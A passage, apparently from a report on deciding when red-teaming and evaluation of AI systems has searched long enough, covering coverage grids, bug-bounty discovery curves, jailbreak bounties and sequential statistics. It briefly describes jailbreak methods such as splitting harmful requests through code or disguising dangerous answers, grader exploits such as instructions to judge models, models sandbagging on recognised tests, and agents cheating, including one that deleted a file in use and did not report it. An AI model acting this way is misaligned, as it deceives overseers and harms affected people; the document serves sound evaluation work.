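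They plan to compare estimates from the same fuzzer with and without coverage feedback, and to test the estimates on artificial programs whose reachable code they know. Each program will get 30 runs of one to two weeks. Even that may be too short, since earlier work found almost no real programs whose coverage had clearly levelled off after seven days. No results appear to be available yet. Until they are, a red team has a stronger reason to continue when the signal is absent than to stop when it appears.

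### A coverage grid for an evaluation

A red team can keep a similar record by listing the parts of an evaluation it could attack and marking those it has attacked. The list should cover groups of tasks, classes of flaw, inputs to the grader and families of attack. BenchJack's eight flaw classes are a reasonable starting point for the classes of flaw. The inputs to the grader are anything that can affect the score, such as the model's answer, the files it leaves behind and any times the grader measures.

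Suppose a company tests an AI agent on three groups of tasks. Software tests grade its code, a judge model grades its replies to harmful requests, and a script grades its research reports by looking for key numbers. The company has two families of attack, automated search and attacks by human experts. The table gives the number of separate campaigns against each flaw in each group, with automated campaigns first and human campaigns second. A dash means the flaw cannot occur in that group.

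| Flaw class | Input to the grader | Coding tasks | Harmful requests | Research reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader trusts results that the agent could have written | Log files | 12 + 3 | – | 4 + 0 |
| Agent can reach the correct answers | Final answer | 8 + 2 | – | 0 + 0 |
| Answer carries instructions to the judge | Final answer | – | 10 + 0 | – |
| Loose matching accepts wrong answers | Final answer | – | – | 6 + 1 |
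| Scoring skips a check | Missing or damaged output | 5 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |

All 51 campaigns failed. If the company treated them as independent trials of the same kind, it could report an upper bound of 5.7% on the success rate. But human experts have attacked only three of the nine possible combinations of flaw and task group, and nobody has attacked another three, which the company could search next. For example, nobody has checked whether the agent could find the key numbers for its research reports online, or whether the script would pass an empty file.

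A filled cell may still contain undiscovered flaws. The one human campaign against loose matching does little by itself to rule out that flaw. Rajan's agent had attacked four of the five graders that later proved faulty, so a grid would have shown the cells for those four as filled. A stricter standard would count a cell as covered only if the attackers also found a flaw that the company had planted there.

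A grid of ten task groups, eight flaw classes, five grader inputs and six attack families would have 2,400 cells, and running one $500 campaign in each would cost $1.2 million. Some combinations will be impossible, and tasks with the same grader can often share a cell. For the remaining cells, a team can follow the idea behind *Green Fuzzing* and start where flaws are most likely or would do the most harm.

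The grid can't show whether it is missing a row. BenchJack's classes come from past cases in which agents could fool a grader or get hold of the answers. None of them covers a developer who trains a model on leaked prompts, or a model that recognises a test and behaves differently. A company could therefore fill every cell and report 100% coverage without having looked for either problem.

Teams can reduce this risk by working from the evaluation's design as well as from past exploits. If the grader receives only files on a fixed list, as in Zeng and colleagues' method, the team can give each file its own row. Outside attackers can also expose gaps. If one finds an exploit that fits no existing row, the team should add a row and lower its coverage figure.

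Groce and Regehr describe another check, in which testers split the work into several separate efforts and stop only when all of them have reached the same coverage or found the same bugs. A red team could do this with separate attackers, as long as they don't share blind spots.

### Measuring coverage of natural language

When a grader is an ordinary program, the team can also measure its code coverage by recording which lines and branches run during the attacks. The team can then examine the ones that never ran, which might include the code that decides the score when a test crashes or a file is missing.

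This does not work for a judge model, which runs essentially the same code on every answer. As with the one-line program that leaks a secret, the first input may cover all of the code without revealing the weakness. Testers would need to count the different meanings they had tried, but natural language has no standard units for this, as code has lines and branches.

Someone therefore has to choose the categories, and the choice can determine the result. One team may treat role-play as a single family of attack, while another divides it into film scripts, games and conversations with fictional experts. If both have tried only film scripts, the first will record role-play as fully covered and the second as one-third covered.

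Software can measure how similar two attacks are in meaning, as Tava did when studying the variety of an attacker's ideas, but someone still has to decide how similar they must be to count as the same attack. A team that reports a coverage percentage for language should therefore publish its categories too, and readers should compare only percentages based on the same categories.

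## Reading a falling rate of discovery

A coverage record shows where a team has searched, but not whether further searching would be worthwhile. To judge that, teams often use a discovery curve, which plots the number of distinct flaws found against the effort spent. The curve usually climbs steeply at first and then more slowly, because people find the easy flaws first. A flat curve does not necessarily mean that few flaws are left.

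Some of the longest records of this kind come from bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders to report security flaws in its products. Usually only the first person to report a flaw gets paid. Many companies run their bounties through platforms such as HackerOne, and AI developers now use bounties to test the safeguards on their models.

### How one searcher runs out of finds

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public bounties on HackerOne and proposed a simple model of why finds become rarer. It follows one researcher, as the field calls people who hunt for bugs, working on one target. The researcher's first find is taken as given, and each further find is a constant fraction β as likely as the one before:

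P(k + 1) = β × P(k)

On average, a researcher finds 1 + β + β² + … = 1 / (1 − β) bugs, however long the bounty stays open. The reasoning is that people find the bugs that suit their particular skills and habits of mind, which they cannot easily change. Newcomers bring different skills and start the process again.

Suppose β is 0.6 and 40 researchers join when a bounty opens. For simplicity, each finds one bug a week until they run out, and no two find the same bug. Another 40 researchers join in week 6.

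| Week | New bugs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40 |
| 2 | 24 |
| 3 | 14 |
| 4 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 6 (40 newcomers join) | 43 |

By the end of week 5, the first group has found about 92 bugs, and without newcomers it would find only about eight more. The fall from 40 to 5 bugs a week is no evidence about how many remain, because the calculation doesn't depend on the number of bugs in the software.

The HackerOne data support the general idea better than the exact formula. Within a single bounty, the number of people who found a k-th bug fell roughly as k^−1.85. On that curve, 28% of the people who found one bug found a second, but 82% of those who found nine found a tenth. A constant β would make the two percentages equal.

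Bug bounties with twice as many researchers received about 2.1 times as many bugs. Maillart and colleagues therefore advise companies to prioritize recruiting new researchers, even over keeping those who have done well. The correlation may arise partly because targets with more bugs attract more researchers.

Bug discoveries peaked within weeks of a bounty program's launch and then fell roughly as t^−0.4, with t in weeks. The rate in week 10 was about 40% of the rate in week 1, and by week 100 it would be about 16%. At that rate of decline, the total keeps growing as t^0.6 and never levels off, so a search twice as long finds about one and a half times as many bugs. That is a better return than in Böhme and Falk's fuzzing data, where each doubling of effort added only a constant number. Individual programs varied a good deal. The discovery rate was almost constant in Twitter's program, and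 it peaked months after launch in that of VKontakte, a Russian social network.

About three years later, Walshe and Simpson, in *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, examined 212 HackerOne bounties and described the rate after the first burst as roughly constant. They show this for only six bounties, and a roughly constant rate would be hard to tell by eye from the slow decline that Maillart and colleagues measured, in which the rate falls only 15% between the end of the second year and the end of the third. On either account, old bounties keep producing valid reports. The average one received 156 a year.

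### Flat curves with flaws remaining

A discovery curve can flatten because a few productive people have left. In Walshe and Simpson's data, the top 100 HackerOne users had submitted more than half of almost 72,000 reports, and the top five had submitted about a tenth. A bug bounty program that loses two or three people like these may look as if it has run out of bugs to find.

The rate of discovery may fall because researchers have moved to a newer bounty. Maillart and colleagues estimate that each new bounty launched in a given month is associated with 1.2 to 2.3 fewer reports at each existing one. Researchers have a financial reason to move. Later finds in the same bounty pay more on average, but they become rarer faster than the pay rises. The expected reward therefore falls for a researcher who keeps searching one bounty, while it rises slightly for one who works across many.

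The rules can also exclude flaws that people can find. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that made the model answer five dangerous biology questions. The prompt had to work in a new chat without triggering moderation, and only the Codex Desktop application was in scope. Someone who needed two prompts, or who broke the same model in another product, would not have qualified for the main prize. A lack of winners would therefore be evidence about that challenge, but would not show whether the model had other weaknesses.

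Finally, the pay may be too low for the work of finding the remaining flaws. Google in effect tested this in July 2024 by raising its rewards.

### What happened when Google paid more

Google raised its maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive services (Tier 0) from $31,337 to $101,010 and left the lowest tier's rewards unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares the 18 months before the increase with the six months after it.

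| | Before, per month | After, per month | Change in average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 0 flaws | 0.33 | 3.33 | +124% |
| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.50 | 5.66 | +128% |

These rates amount to six Tier 0 flaws in 18 months, then 20 in the next six. The first six were better evidence of what people would look for at the old reward than of how many flaws remained. Someone who saw only those 18 months could have wrongly concluded that Google's most sensitive services had almost no flaws left to find.

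The number of newcomers each month hardly changed, but a few of them were very productive. Researchers who had taken part before the increase also found more of the valuable flaws after it, so some of them had probably been able to find such flaws all along.

The increase in pay may not explain the whole rise. Google opened a separate bounty for its Cloud products in October 2024, which brought publicity of its own. Excluding the Cloud flaws removes the rise in the total but not the rise in valuable flaws. The researchers also didn't know how many flaws existed at any time, and new code may have added some. Two other Google bounties whose posted rewards had not changed showed no significant rise, so a general surge in bug hunting is a less likely explanation.

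Higher payments raised the total number of flaws found far less than the number of valuable ones. The estimates imply that doubling the average payment would bring in about 20% more flaws of all types combined. This may help explain why Walshe and Simpson found that a bounty's average payment accounted for only 5% of the variation in how many reports it received. Minor flaws make up much of any total, and companies with well-protected products may have to pay more for each find. A team should therefore draw a separate curve for serious flaws, since a steady flow of minor ones can hide that nobody is looking for anything harder.

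### Flaws that other people would find

A flat curve also reflects only what the people who searched found. In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues compared 25,358 security reports on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, with 6,066 on Firefox. They sorted the reports by whether they came from the browser's own staff or from outsiders.

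Staff and outsiders found significantly different kinds of flaw. In Chromium, staff most often reported code that read or wrote beyond its allotted memory, while outsiders most often reported code that used memory it had already released. In Firefox, the flaws that criminals or spies had exploited were most often in a component called XPConnect, where outsiders rarely reported flaws. The comparison with attackers is rough, because the researchers could identify only 18 exploited flaws in Firefox and 37 in Chromium. Still, when a company stops receiving outside reports, it has learned little about what its own staff or an attacker would find next.

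Atefi and colleagues also measured how often a second person independently reported a known flaw. This happened to between 4% and 12% of flaws, depending on the browser and on whether the flaw affected a finished release or a version still in development. In capture–recapture analysis, so little overlap suggests that many flaws remain undiscovered. However, the overlap is also reduced because developers patched a fifth of the flaws within five days and because hunters have little reason to report a flaw that they know someone else has reported.

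The timing of repeat reports is more informative. On the curve fitted to the Chromium data, an unpatched flaw had about a 1% chance of being reported again on the first day after the original report, and about 0.2% on the tenth. The researchers infer that there is a limited pool of easy flaws, which several people find at about the same time, and that other flaws can stay hidden for a long time. The bend in a discovery curve may therefore mark when the easy flaws run out.

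### Measuring effort instead of time

Most published curves have calendar time on the horizontal axis, so a falling rate looks the same whether testers are leaving or all still at work. Suppose a bounty receives reports of 12 new flaws in January, six in February and three in March. The table shows what this decline could mean in each case.

| Month | New flaws | Hours worked if people leave | Hours per flaw | Hours worked if people stay | Hours per flaw |
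|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 12 | 600 | 50 | 600 | 50 |
| February | 6 | 300 | 50 | 600 | 100 |
| March | 3 | 150 | 50 | 600 | 200 |

The two cases look identical when discoveries are plotted by month. When they are plotted by hours worked, the first case is a straight line, and the bounty needs more people. Flaws are becoming harder to find only in the second case. Maillart and colleagues had no data on hours, which they name as a limitation, so nobody can tell how much of their t^−0.4 decline comes from people leaving.

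Counting hours alone is not enough either, because testers' skill varies so much. Most people who submit a first report to Google never find a real flaw. If a thousand beginners joined a bug bounty, total hours would rise sharply but finds would barely increase, and the curve would flatten for a reason unrelated to the target. A team should therefore log each person's hours, experience and tools, and look first at the curve for people who have found flaws before. For an automated attacker, it should log the computing budget and the model used.

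### Bounties on AI safeguards

AI developers have published few figures of this kind. Most of their bounties require a universal jailbreak that works on every question in a set, a stricter standard than FAR.AI's 75%. Successes are therefore rare, and the curves are mostly flat from the start.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a private bounty on a prototype filter that watches a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. A successful jailbreak had to yield detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* reports that Anthropic offered $15,000 and that no participant succeeded. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes the eight-level public challenge that Anthropic held next, in February 2025. Four teams won a total of $55,000, and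 participants found one universal jailbreak within about a week.

| Search | Participants | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's private bounty | 183 | over 3,000 hours in two months | no universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's public challenge | 339 | over 300,000 chat interactions in about a week | one universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's tests of its next filter | not given | over 1,700 hours, 198,000 attempts | one high-risk flaw, no universal jailbreak |
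| Gray Swan's public contest, November 2026 | 4,508 | 5.7 million messages | 157,308 successes by 1,179 people |

The first two results are compatible, even though one search failed and the other succeeded. If one person in 339 can find a universal jailbreak, there is a 58% chance that a group of 183 contains nobody who can. The private bounty's 3,000 hours are weaker evidence than they seem, because much depended on how many different people took part. The comparison is loose, since the challenges differed and the private one used a prototype.

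Anthropic kept testing after the bounties and found two broad classes of attack that still worked. In one, the attacker splits a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, scatters them through computer code, and asks the model to reassemble them. In the other, the attacker has the model disguise its answer, for example by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents a new filter that reads each reply together with its prompt. This filter cut successful attacks by human attackers by more than half.

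Red-teamers then spent over 1,700 hours on the improved system and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. The lack of a universal jailbreak is weak evidence that the system improved, because a 1,700-hour search would find none 57% of the time even if red-teamers found one every 3,000 hours on average. The fall in ordinary successes is better evidence, because there were enough of them to compare.

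OpenAI has run a series of biology bounties without publishing a comparable record. *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited attacks on ChatGPT agent. *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) set ten questions and offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 for the first team to answer them all using several prompts. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) made the bounty permanent and private, doubled the main prize to $50,000 and required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The announcements include the terms but not the number of participants, hours or finds. An outsider therefore can't tell whether OpenAI raised the prize because nobody was winning it, because too few people were trying, or because a jailbreak had become more valuable to the company.

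Gray Swan publishes much more about its Arena, a platform for public red-teaming contests that has paid out over $1 million in prizes since September 2024. The figures in the table are listed alongside its newest contest. About a quarter of the participants broke at least one model, and those who did averaged 133 successes each. But Gray Swan counts successes, not distinct methods, so the 157,308 successes could come from thousands of ideas or from a few dozen that people reused. It also doesn't report how many hours participants spent. The figures help compare models attacked by the same crowd, but they can't show whether the crowd is running out of ideas.

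If break rates fall over the next few years, some of the fall may come from a loss of skilled attackers. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the leading models. In 2024 most targets were chatbots, and the best performer was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking them. Attacking an agent can mean planting hidden text on a website or posting images to a forum, which takes more technical skill. Fredrikson said the Arena's community of about 15,000 has not shrunk, but only because the company works to keep people engaged. Gray Swan has a commercial interest in recruiting, though, and a $300,000 contest was opening that day.

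### A new kind of searcher

The model of Maillart and colleagues predicts that discoveries will pick up again after levelling off if people with new skills join the search, and the same should be true of new tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* mentions that intensive automated red-teaming found universal jailbreaks, which the company addressed in GPT-5.6. It does not say how much computing this took, but a lack of new reports from a bounty program for human testers would have been a poor guide to what the automated search could find.

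Graders show the same effect. In Rajan's tests, a newer model found exploits for more than twice as many programming tasks as an older one. A decline in the older model's discoveries would have shown that it had few exploits left to find, not that the tasks were sound. Google's results also need updating for this reason. Wang and colleagues' data on Google's rewards come from 2024, before the current AI bug-hunting tools appeared, and they expect such tools to change the economics of the work dramatically.

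When a much more capable model becomes available, the easiest way to check a flat discovery curve is to run that model briefly on the old target. If it finds something within hours that people had missed for months, the curve had levelled off because of the searchers' limits rather than a lack of things left to find.

### Putting a price on a flat curve

With hours on the horizontal axis, a team can turn a flat stretch into a claim about cost. If successes arrive at a steady rate, the rule of three applies to hours as well as attempts, so T hours without a success imply, with 95% confidence, an average of at least T/3 hours per success. Anthropic's 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak therefore imply an average of at least about 570 hours per success. At an assumed $100 an hour, a success would cost similar people with the same access at least $57,000 on average. The steady rate is a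 generous assumption, since people learn as they go and some are far better than others.

An unclaimed reward is a less reliable sign of what a jailbreak costs to find. A $50,000 bounty may go uncollected even if finding a jailbreak costs less than that, because the person who could find it may not have heard of the bounty, may not have been accepted into it, or may prefer to keep the method or sell it elsewhere. Wang and colleagues note that brokers who buy software flaws for attackers offer far more than companies do, though only for a narrow range of flaws. Companies also change their own prices. OpenAI's general bounty for security flaws now pays up to $172,000 for exceptional finds, according to Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

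Google's experience suggests testing a flat curve before relying on it, by changing the conditions and seeing whether it stays flat. If experienced attackers have spent 500 hours on a grader without finding a new exploit, the team could double the reward, recruit people who have never seen the grader, allow methods that the rules had excluded, and pay for another 500 hours. If new exploits then appear, the curve had been flat mostly because of the old conditions.

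If the second 500 hours also turn up no exploits, the team can claim that attackers like these need at least 330 hours per exploit on average. At $150 an hour, each exploit would cost at least about $50,000. This may be enough for a benchmark that ranks programming tools, but not for one that determines whether a developer can launch a lucrative product.

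## Stopping while watching the results

A team that adds another 500 hours because the first 500 found nothing is basing the length of its search on the results. This is often sensible, but an ordinary confidence bound assumes that the team chose its stopping rule before it saw any results. If the team can continue until its record looks good, a flawed evaluation will pass more often than the stated error rate.

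### Extra chances to pass

Suppose a team wants to show that fewer than 5% of attack campaigns against its grader succeed. If the team fixes the number of campaigns in advance, 59 independent campaigns that all fail are enough for 95% confidence. The team runs 59 campaigns, and one succeeds. Someone then points out that a plan for 93 campaigns with at most one success would also have given 95% confidence, so the team runs another 34, which all fail.

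Under either plan alone, a grader with a true success rate of 5% would pass at most 5% of the time. But this team gave itself two chances, which raises the error rate to 7.5%. If it would also have accepted two successes in 124 campaigns, the error rate is 9.3%. More looks can raise the error rate much further. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) simulated studies comparing two groups that did not differ. With 100 checks of the results and a rule to stop at the first "significant" one, 37.6% of the studies reported a difference.

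Looking at the results during testing does no harm if it can't create another way to pass. In the earlier plan for 29 campaigns, the company could stop early only if it found an exploit, in which case its claim failed.

Tava faced this problem when measuring how far an attacker's ideas had narrowed. Every four rounds of training, the study checked whether variety had clearly fallen by more than a quarter. All the checks at rounds 4 and 8 fell short, one of them by only 0.004 on a scale where 1 means no loss. When Tava decided to end training after round 12, partly because of the budget, interim measurements in all three runs had already crossed the threshold. The final checks then met the criterion. The paper therefore calls its confidence intervals "nominal", since their true error rate may be higher than stated.

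### Betting against a hypothesis

An e-process is a running measure of evidence whose error guarantee holds no matter how often a team checks the results or when the team stops. Patra and Jha compare it to the winnings of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler is unlikely to get rich. A fortune is therefore evidence that the hypothesis is false.

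Here the hypothesis is that at least 5% of campaigns succeed, and the gambler bets that the rate is 1%. Each result multiplies the gambler's money by its probability at a rate of 1%, divided by its probability at 5%:

- a failed campaign multiplies it by 0.99 / 0.95, or about 1.042
- a successful campaign multiplies it by 0.01 / 0.05, or 0.2

If the true rate is 5%, the average multiplier is 0.95 × (0.99 / 0.95) + 0.05 × 0.2, which is exactly 1. At higher rates it is below 1, so the gambler loses money on average.

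According to Ville's inequality, if the hypothesis is true, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/α dollars is at most α. For an error rate of 5%, the threshold is $20. The limit holds because a gambler who always quit at $20, and got there more than one time in 20, would end with more than the starting $1 on average, which is impossible when none of the bets is favourable. The textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes the inequality as an extension of Markov's inequality, which gives the same limit for a single moment chosen in advance.

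The team can therefore check after every campaign and stop as soon as the total reaches 20.

| Successful campaigns | Failures needed to reach 20 | Total campaigns | Total if fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73 | 73 | 59 |
| 1 | 112 | 113 | 93 |
| 2 | 151 | 153 | 124 |

One success cuts the gambler's money to a fifth, and the gambler needs about 39 more failures to win it back. In Patra and Jha's simulation, an e-process reduced the share of false positives from 37.6% to 2.2%.

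### What the freedom to stop costs

At $500 per campaign, 73 failed campaigns cost $36,500, while 59 cost $29,500. For the extra $7,000, the team can continue after a success without raising its error rate. If the true success rate is 1%, a fixed plan of 59 campaigns has a 55% chance of supporting the claim. The e-process has a 48% chance of supporting it by campaign 73 and a 72% chance by campaign 113, and is almost certain to support it given enough campaigns.

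The team also has to choose its bet well. A bet on 1% makes money in the long run only if the true rate is below about 2.5%. If the true rate is 3%, the team will probably never reach 20, even though the claim is correct. Betting on 3% would fix this, but the team would then need 144 straight failures to reach 20. The team may change its bet between campaigns, as long as it sets each bet before seeing the result.

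The threshold of 20 limits the error rate for a search of any length, so it is stricter than necessary for a short one. If the team in the example can run at most 150 campaigns, its chance of wrongly passing a grader with a 5% success rate is about 3.5%. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) analyses this gap and gives a way to check whether a different threshold would keep the error rate within its limit.

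An e-process can also handle attempts that build on one another, but it then supports a weaker conclusion. It tests the hypothesis that every attempt has at least a 5% chance of success, whatever happened before. Reaching 20 is evidence against that hypothesis, but the chance may have been below 5% only in the early attempts. An e-process based on single attempts could reach 20 long before a slow attack works, so separate campaigns are still the safer unit.

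### Two hypotheses for one audit

Many auditors choose each test case based on the previous results, and stop when they think they have seen enough. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, use e-processes to work out what such an audit can establish. They define a failure mode as a group of inputs on which a system's average score falls below a set standard. The group must also make up a minimum share of all inputs, which was 5% in their experiments.

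The audit then tests two hypotheses by running an e-process against each. The model's hypothesis is that no failure mode exists. The auditor's hypothesis is that their strategy will find one within a budget of m test cases and keep choosing cases from failing groups after that. If the evidence against the model's hypothesis reaches the threshold first, the auditor has found a failure mode. If the evidence against the auditor's hypothesis reaches it first, the model passes.

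The bet against the auditor can't begin until the budget of m cases has run out. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do better than chance before then, because an auditor who is about to find a flaw may have the same record so far as one who never will.

Both hypotheses can be false, since a system may have a failure mode that this auditor would never find and so pass without being sound. Zhou and colleagues prove that the two hypotheses become exact opposites as m grows, but only if the auditor would eventually find any failure mode above the minimum size. Under that condition, passing means that no such failure mode exists. An auditor who samples at random and learns from the results can in principle meet the condition with unlimited data, but one with a permanent blind spot cannot meet it with any budget.

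The minimum size seriously limits red-teaming. An exploit that requires one exact phrase may work every time and still affect far less than 5% of inputs, so it would not count as a failure mode. Red-teamers also usually write their own test cases instead of drawing them from a known population. Zhou and colleagues point out that a clean result then applies only to the auditor's version of the population, which may be biased.

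Tests of the method used simulated answers to 448 science questions, with a standard of 85% correct. In some tests, the system was deliberately weakened in chemistry, which in the worst case cut its accuracy there to between 25% and 40%. One auditor retrained a small prediction model after every answer and used it to look for questions the system would get wrong. This auditor found the weakness much more often than auditors who spread their questions evenly across subjects or relied on a model trained beforehand. An auditor who knew where the weakness was could prove it with only 15 to 25 questions.

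The weaker auditors often passed flawed systems. These results were statistically correct, because the systems had passed those particular audits, but a reader could easily take them to mean that the systems were robust. Zhou and colleagues connect this to Feffer and colleagues' warning about "security theater". The stronger auditors needed more questions to pass a system with no weakness, because they were better at finding the questions it was most likely to get wrong.

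A second experiment used real errors by a program that extracts information about patients' circumstances, such as their housing, from clinical notes. The program agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. Eleven of the 28 categories fell below the standard of 83%. The adaptive auditor was not given the categories' accuracy, but it learned to concentrate on the weak ones. In both experiments, the most effective e-process adjusted its bets to the observed failure rate and allowed for a slow start while the auditor was learning. All the auditors were automated, so the study doesn't show how well the method works with human red-teamers.

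### Stopping when an estimate is precise

Another kind of stopping rule ends a test once it has measured a score precisely enough. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published optstop, a free program that does this for evaluations of language models. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes how it works. After each batch of trials, optstop calculates a credible interval, a range that contains the true score with a stated probability if its statistical model is right. It then applies two rules:

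- The precision rule stops the test when the interval is narrow enough. In Pilditch's experiments, this meant a 97% interval less than five percentage points wide.
- The stabilisation rule stops the test when more data has almost ceased to narrow the interval.

If neither condition is met, the evaluation runs to its planned end. The program applies the rules both to repeated runs of one task and to a model's overall score on a group of tasks, so an evaluator can stop repeating tasks that give consistent results and use the saved runs elsewhere.

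Pilditch tried optstop in nine settings, each with about 2,000 planned trials, covering three kinds of score and low, medium and high performance. It would have cut the number of trials by 57% to 97%. Scores from the shortened tests differed from the full results by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most. AISI's *Optimal stopping* says the savings may be smaller for evaluations with fewer planned trials.

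These intervals don't have the same guarantee as an e-process. Pilditch argues that Bayesian conclusions, which combine the data with a prior belief, are valid whatever the reason for stopping. Patra and Jha agree that the stopping rule does not change the calculated probabilities, but warn that decisions based on them can have a high error rate with some priors. In one of Pilditch's simulations, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time contained it only about 80% of the time.

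The larger problem for red-teaming is that a search can estimate the average success rate precisely and still miss a rare exploit. Such an exploit hardly affects the average, but it refutes a claim that no exploit exists. For example, a simplified precision rule might treat all attempts alike and start by considering every success rate equally likely. After 68 straight failures, the 97% interval runs from zero to just under 5%, which is narrow enough for the rule to end the search. If an exploit works on one attempt in 1,000, those 68 attempts will miss it 93% of the time.

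AISI recognises this danger, so when the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five before checking whether it is narrow enough. With the same adjustment, the simplified rule would require 348 failures but still miss the one-in-1,000 exploit 71% of the time.

Pilditch tested the safeguard on simulated data with a true success rate of 0.65%. Without it, the program stopped after 120 trials and estimated the rate at 2.7%. With it, the program continued for 910 trials and estimated the rate at 0.8%. However, this test applied the safeguard to any estimate below 10%, while the default limit is 1%. An early estimate of 2.7% might not have triggered the safeguard under the default settings.

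The stabilisation rule has a similar weakness. During a long run of failures, each new failure changes the estimate very little, so further testing appears uninformative. But Deep and colleagues found that an attack can suddenly succeed after such a run. Pilditch also warns that the results may be invalid if testers choose tasks adaptively, as most red-teamers do. Before using such a rule, a team could replay old searches that found an exploit late and check whether the rule would have stopped them too soon.

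### Comparing another hour with its cost

A team also needs to know whether more searching is worth the money. The economic rule is to continue as long as

chance of finding a new flaw in the next hour × loss avoided by fixing it > cost of the hour

*A Poisson Fishing Model* (Ferguson, 1994) describes versions of this rule for fishing, proofreading and software testing. Rasmussen and Starr (1979) published a version for biologists looking for new species, in which the searcher uses the Good–Turing estimate of the chance of a discovery.

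Suppose the team behind the earlier log of 200 successful exploits makes five attempts an hour at a cost of $150, and that fixing a flaw avoids an average loss of $20,000, including losses to other people. The second row of the table shows a hypothetical version of the same log after more searching.

| Attempts | Successes | Flaws seen once | Chance of a new flaw per hour | Expected loss avoided per hour |
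|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 200 | 12 | 3% | $600 |
| 6,000 | 600 | 4 | 0.33% | $67 |

The team should continue after 2,000 attempts and stop by 6,000. But the decision to stop depends on a count of only four flaws. If the count had been nine, another hour would have been worth exactly its cost. A search that finds nine such flaws on average will find four or fewer about 5% of the time, so the team could be stopping too soon.

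The estimate matters even more when a missed flaw could be disastrous. *When Should You Stop Looking for a Possibly-Extinct Species?* quotes ecologists who valued rediscovering the ivory-billed woodpecker so highly that they would stop searching only when they had seen every species in the sample at least twice. A red team could copy this rule by continuing until every flaw in its log appears at least twice. After 600 successes, however, the true chance that the next one reveals a new flaw could still be about 0.5%, or 0.25% per hour. If a flaw could cause a $100 million loss, another hour might be worth $250,000.

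If there have been no successes, the team can use an upper bound instead. After 400 hours without a success, the rule of three puts the chance of one in the next hour at no more than about 0.75%, assuming a steady rate. At $20,000 per flaw, another hour is worth at most about $150, so the team can reasonably stop.

Looking only one hour ahead works if discoveries become less likely as the search continues. Ferguson notes that this may not hold when the number of bugs is very uncertain, because finding one can be a sign that there are many more. A discovery may also open up a new part of the system, as it did in some of Böhme and Falk's fuzzing runs. In these cases, another hour may be worthwhile because of what it leads to, even if it doesn't seem worthwhile by itself.

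A team following the economic rule may also have to stop when it knows that many flaws remain. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016) applies a 1988 version of the rule to a simulated program with 1,250 bugs. Finding a bug before release saves as much as a fifth of a day's testing costs, so the team should stop when it expects to find fewer than five a day. It reaches that point on day 82, with 989 bugs found and 261 remaining. If finding a bug before release saved the cost of a full day's testing, the team would continue until about 52 were left. The example makes the rule look more reliable than it would be in practice, because the paper estimates the rate of discovery from the whole test period, including days after the team would have stopped.

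A weak attacker can satisfy the economic rule quickly, since it has little chance of finding anything in the next hour. The team still has to decide what its results support, and an e-process can help even if the search ends early. If the team stops for economic reasons after 60 straight failed campaigns, the gambler who bet on a rate of 1% would have $11.88. Dividing 1 by that figure gives an error rate of 8.4%, so the team can claim with about 92% confidence that fewer than 5% of such campaigns would succeed.

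## When the tested model is itself the adversary

The attackers discussed so far have mostly been people or programs that a team chose, but the tested model can also distort its own score. It may take a shortcut because the grader rewards the result regardless of how the model gets it, as IQuest-Coder-V1 did when it copied official fixes. Or it may recognise a test and act differently than it would in use, by hiding an ability or behaving unusually well.

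### Why failed attacks are better evidence about shortcuts

A model can take a shortcut only if the evaluation has a flaw. Red-teamers look for the same flaws in the same environment, so if they find none, the model is less likely to find one. The team can also read the model's runs and remove any passes the model did not earn, without working out what it intended. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, explains that a measurement goes wrong when a solution violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model intended.

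A model that recognises a test can make the result misleading without exploiting a flaw in the grader. If it deliberately fails a test of hacking skill, a perfect grader will correctly mark its answers wrong. After 299 failed campaigns against that grader, the team can claim that fewer than 1% of such campaigns would succeed. But the team has learned nothing about whether the model held back, because the attackers were trying to fool the grader and had no influence over the model's strategy.

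Attacking the model directly helps only a little, because the model may respond differently if it takes the prompts for a test, and a long series of attacks looks very much like one. A model that has learned to avoid a harm should still avoid it after release, but one that behaves well only in tests may not, even though both get the same score.

### How often current models cheat

Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments and five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished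 without reporting it.

The table gives the average share of runs with cheating for nine of the 20 models.

| Model (developer) | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
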